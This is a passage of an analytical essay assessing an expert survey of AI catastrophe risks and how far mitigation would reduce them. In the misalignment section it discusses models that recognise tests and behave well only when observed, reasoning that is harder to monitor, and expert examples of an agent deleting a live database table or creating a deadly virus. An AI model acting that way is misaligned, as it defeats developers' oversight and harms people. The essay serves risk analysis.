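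The survey also gives reason to doubt that mitigation will happen by itself. Participants assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, but judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. One expert described an extreme version of the incentive behind the dangerous valley, in which developers could gain trillions of dollars from automating the economy but would not have to pay for the casualties if the result was human extinction. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that voluntary action is not enough and recommends enforceable rules such as liability and compulsory insurance.

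The surprisingly large fall in the figure for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, may come from the wording of the scenario. Experts who imagined governments and companies all making an effort may have assumed that nobody would have to slow down alone.

### Threshold, horizon and overlap

The survey used a low threshold for catastrophe compared with most discussions of existential risk. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and so would human extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because damage had already exceeded that. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the probability of a disaster killing more than 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. A ranking by the chance of extinction could differ from the panel's, because some risks can easily cost $100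 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

The five-year horizon also affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues chose it because a shorter one might have limited the experts to current capabilities, and a longer one would have made their answers more speculative. One participant expected many narrow AI systems to cause smaller misalignment failures in that time, so they gave less weight to extreme outcomes than they would have if a single superintelligence had seemed likely. Anyone who expects the most dangerous misaligned systems to appear in 2035 would leave them out of an estimate for 2030.

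Business as usual has also changed since the autumn of 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems became more capable, and both companies added controls that the experts would have counted as further mitigation. Anyone who estimates the risk with those controls in place and then subtracts the panel's 43% or 47% would count part of the response twice.

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues count deliberate use of AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, but harm from dangerous capabilities can come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. If four of the 12 points left for dangerous capabilities came from misaligned systems, and the experts had not already counted them under misalignment, misalignment would rise from 9% to 13%, above weapons and cyberattacks at 12%. But some of the other eight points would belong to misuse, and adding those to weapons and cyberattacks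 could put that category ahead again. The published figures do not show how to divide the 12 points.

The overlap also makes it wrong to add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to combine the figures.

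### How well fixes for misalignment work

After the panel gave its estimates, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers (AI systems that do research themselves) had mitigated all ten target failures, one of the more encouraging results on misalignment. If such systems can do much of the work, alignment research no longer depends only on a small number of human specialists, which weakens one reason for Bensinger's pessimism.

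Ten successes are a small sample. If automated researchers could mitigate only 74% of failures in general, they would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten cases. Somebody also has to identify a failure before it can become a target, so the result is evidence about repairing known faults and provides little evidence about finding concealed ones.

Because models increasingly recognise tests, it can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases, both in tests and in real use. A repair lowers the rate in real use to 10%, but the model now recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It misbehaves in 10% of the remaining tests, which is 1% of all tests. Its developers would conclude that the repair had removed 95% of the misbehaviour, although it had removed only half.

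In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines control, such as models recognising when they are being tested, as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to notice problems, but this reasoning has become harder to monitor. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, even in safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The same difficulty applies to automated researchers, because someone has to check that their fixes work.

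The experts' average estimate for misalignment fell by almost half, but their comments were more sceptical. One thought pragmatic measures would reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another wrote that researchers had "no unified theory" of how to understand or mitigate goals that emerge in AI systems. A more hopeful participant thought control methods and ways of detecting scheming might reduce the risk of catastrophe before AI systems could improve themselves.

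The breadth of the misalignment category may explain part of this. One expert's example was a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars. The same expert also imagined an AI system that ran laboratory experiments and created a deadly virus in pursuit of its task. Ordinary engineering should work well against faults that customers notice the same day. If the experts had such faults in mind, the 47% overstates how well mitigation would work against a system that hides its aims.

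For concealed misalignment, the evidence supports only a modest estimate of the share of risk that responses will avert. Developers are getting better at repairing the failures they find, but their methods for finding failures and confirming repairs are becoming less reliable. Better tests could change that, and Bengio and colleagues prioritize evaluations that still work when a model can recognize them, along with secure access for independent testers.

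### How well safeguards against misuse work

Even on a company's own servers, refusals, monitoring and account bans have limits. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical abilities relevant to misuse, and that people can consistently get round the safeguards on such models. These safeguards may still stop careless novices, but they are weakest against the people with the most skill and patience.

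Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a larger problem. Bengio and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the capability. So even perfect safeguards on closed models would only delay criminals' access to a new capability, unless the developers of open models withheld that capability.

The benefit of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a new hacking capability would cause the same expected harm in every month of a five-year period, and an open model acquires it four months after the closed model. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would prevent four months of harm out of 60, or about 7%. If defenders used those four months to repair half of the weaknesses that the capability exposes, they would also halve the harm in the remaining 56 months, bringing the total prevented to 53%. With a lag of 12 months, and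 three-quarters of the weaknesses repaired by the end of it, the total would be 80%.

In these examples, most of the benefit comes from the repairs. Bengio and colleagues moved in the same direction in 2026, when they made resilience a research area of its own because misuse and malfunctions kept increasing despite attempts to prevent them. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour resilience.

Cybersecurity offers a clear example of resilience. According to Bengio and colleagues, new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws as fast as they are found. If a maintenance team used to receive ten reports a month and now receives 110, but can repair only 30, its backlog grows by 80 a month. Attackers with open models may find and exploit the same unrepaired flaws. Bengio and colleagues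 therefore call for faster patching, including in critical infrastructure, and for AI tools that help defenders more than attackers.

Defenders against biological weapons have fewer quick fixes. Even Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed fast, took longer than a few months. Screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a person with dangerous instructions to buy the materials, and it does not depend on controlling the AI model. The screening has to be international, or buyers will go to a supplier that doesn't do it.

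Developers can also make open models safer before publishing them. Of the current safeguards, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest to undo. Researchers are trying to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but they haven't yet shown that others can't easily train it back in. Both methods depend on every developer of a sufficiently capable open model using them.

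Some risks persist because people do not use existing remedies enough. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting companies to agree on standards and adopt them, and making safeguards hard to remove. More research would do little to reduce this misuse if companies did not apply the results.

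Society seems able to avert a large part of the risk from AI-assisted hacking if it makes repairs before open models catch up. It is less clear that society can avert as much of the risk from biological weapons, because defences take longer to build and one successful attack could be a catastrophe. The panel combined both risks in a single category, along with autonomous weapons that states develop openly, so its 43% is an average over very different problems.

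### Risks that technical safeguards do not reach

Five risks stayed above 10% in the panel. Making models better behaved would do little to reduce three of them: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Making a system more obedient doesn't reduce the electricity it uses or the number of workers it can replace.

The experts mostly thought these risks persist because of economic and political conditions. Larger companies can buy computing power more cheaply, access to the best models helps a firm build even better ones, and commercial success brings political influence. One participant called power centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce because the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to profit from it, which is another form of the bad principal problem.

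Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections instead. Governments know how to use these tools, but the panel expected pragmatic efforts to avert only 39% of the risk from power centralisation. For environmental harm, the panel expected them to avert 29%. One expert on environmental harm thought nobody was likely to tackle the problem in the current political situation. If that is right, the 29% estimate is too high.

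### Large residual risks after strong responses

The panel expected society's response to avert 43% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, but only 29% of the risk from environmental harm. Both ended at 12% because the risk from weapons and cyberattacks started four percentage points higher. The final figures alone therefore don't show the difference in expected response.

Reducing the risk from weapons and cyberattacks to 5% would mean averting 76% of it, and reaching 1% would mean averting 95%. Even 5% over five years would be high by the standards of other industries. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and would probably legally require further mitigation.

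The average severity of harm follows a similar pattern. On the survey's scale from 1 to 5, weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 under business as usual. Mitigation lowered the scores of the various risks by 0.36 to 0.53, which would leave weapons and cyberattacks at about 3. The survey calls this level "substantial", meaning up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses.

A response also has to last. If the risk from weapons and cyberattacks stayed the same in each five-year period and people added no further measures, the chance of a catastrophe over twenty years would be 61% under business as usual and 40% with mitigation. The mitigation would therefore avert about a third of the risk over twenty years, compared with 43% over five.
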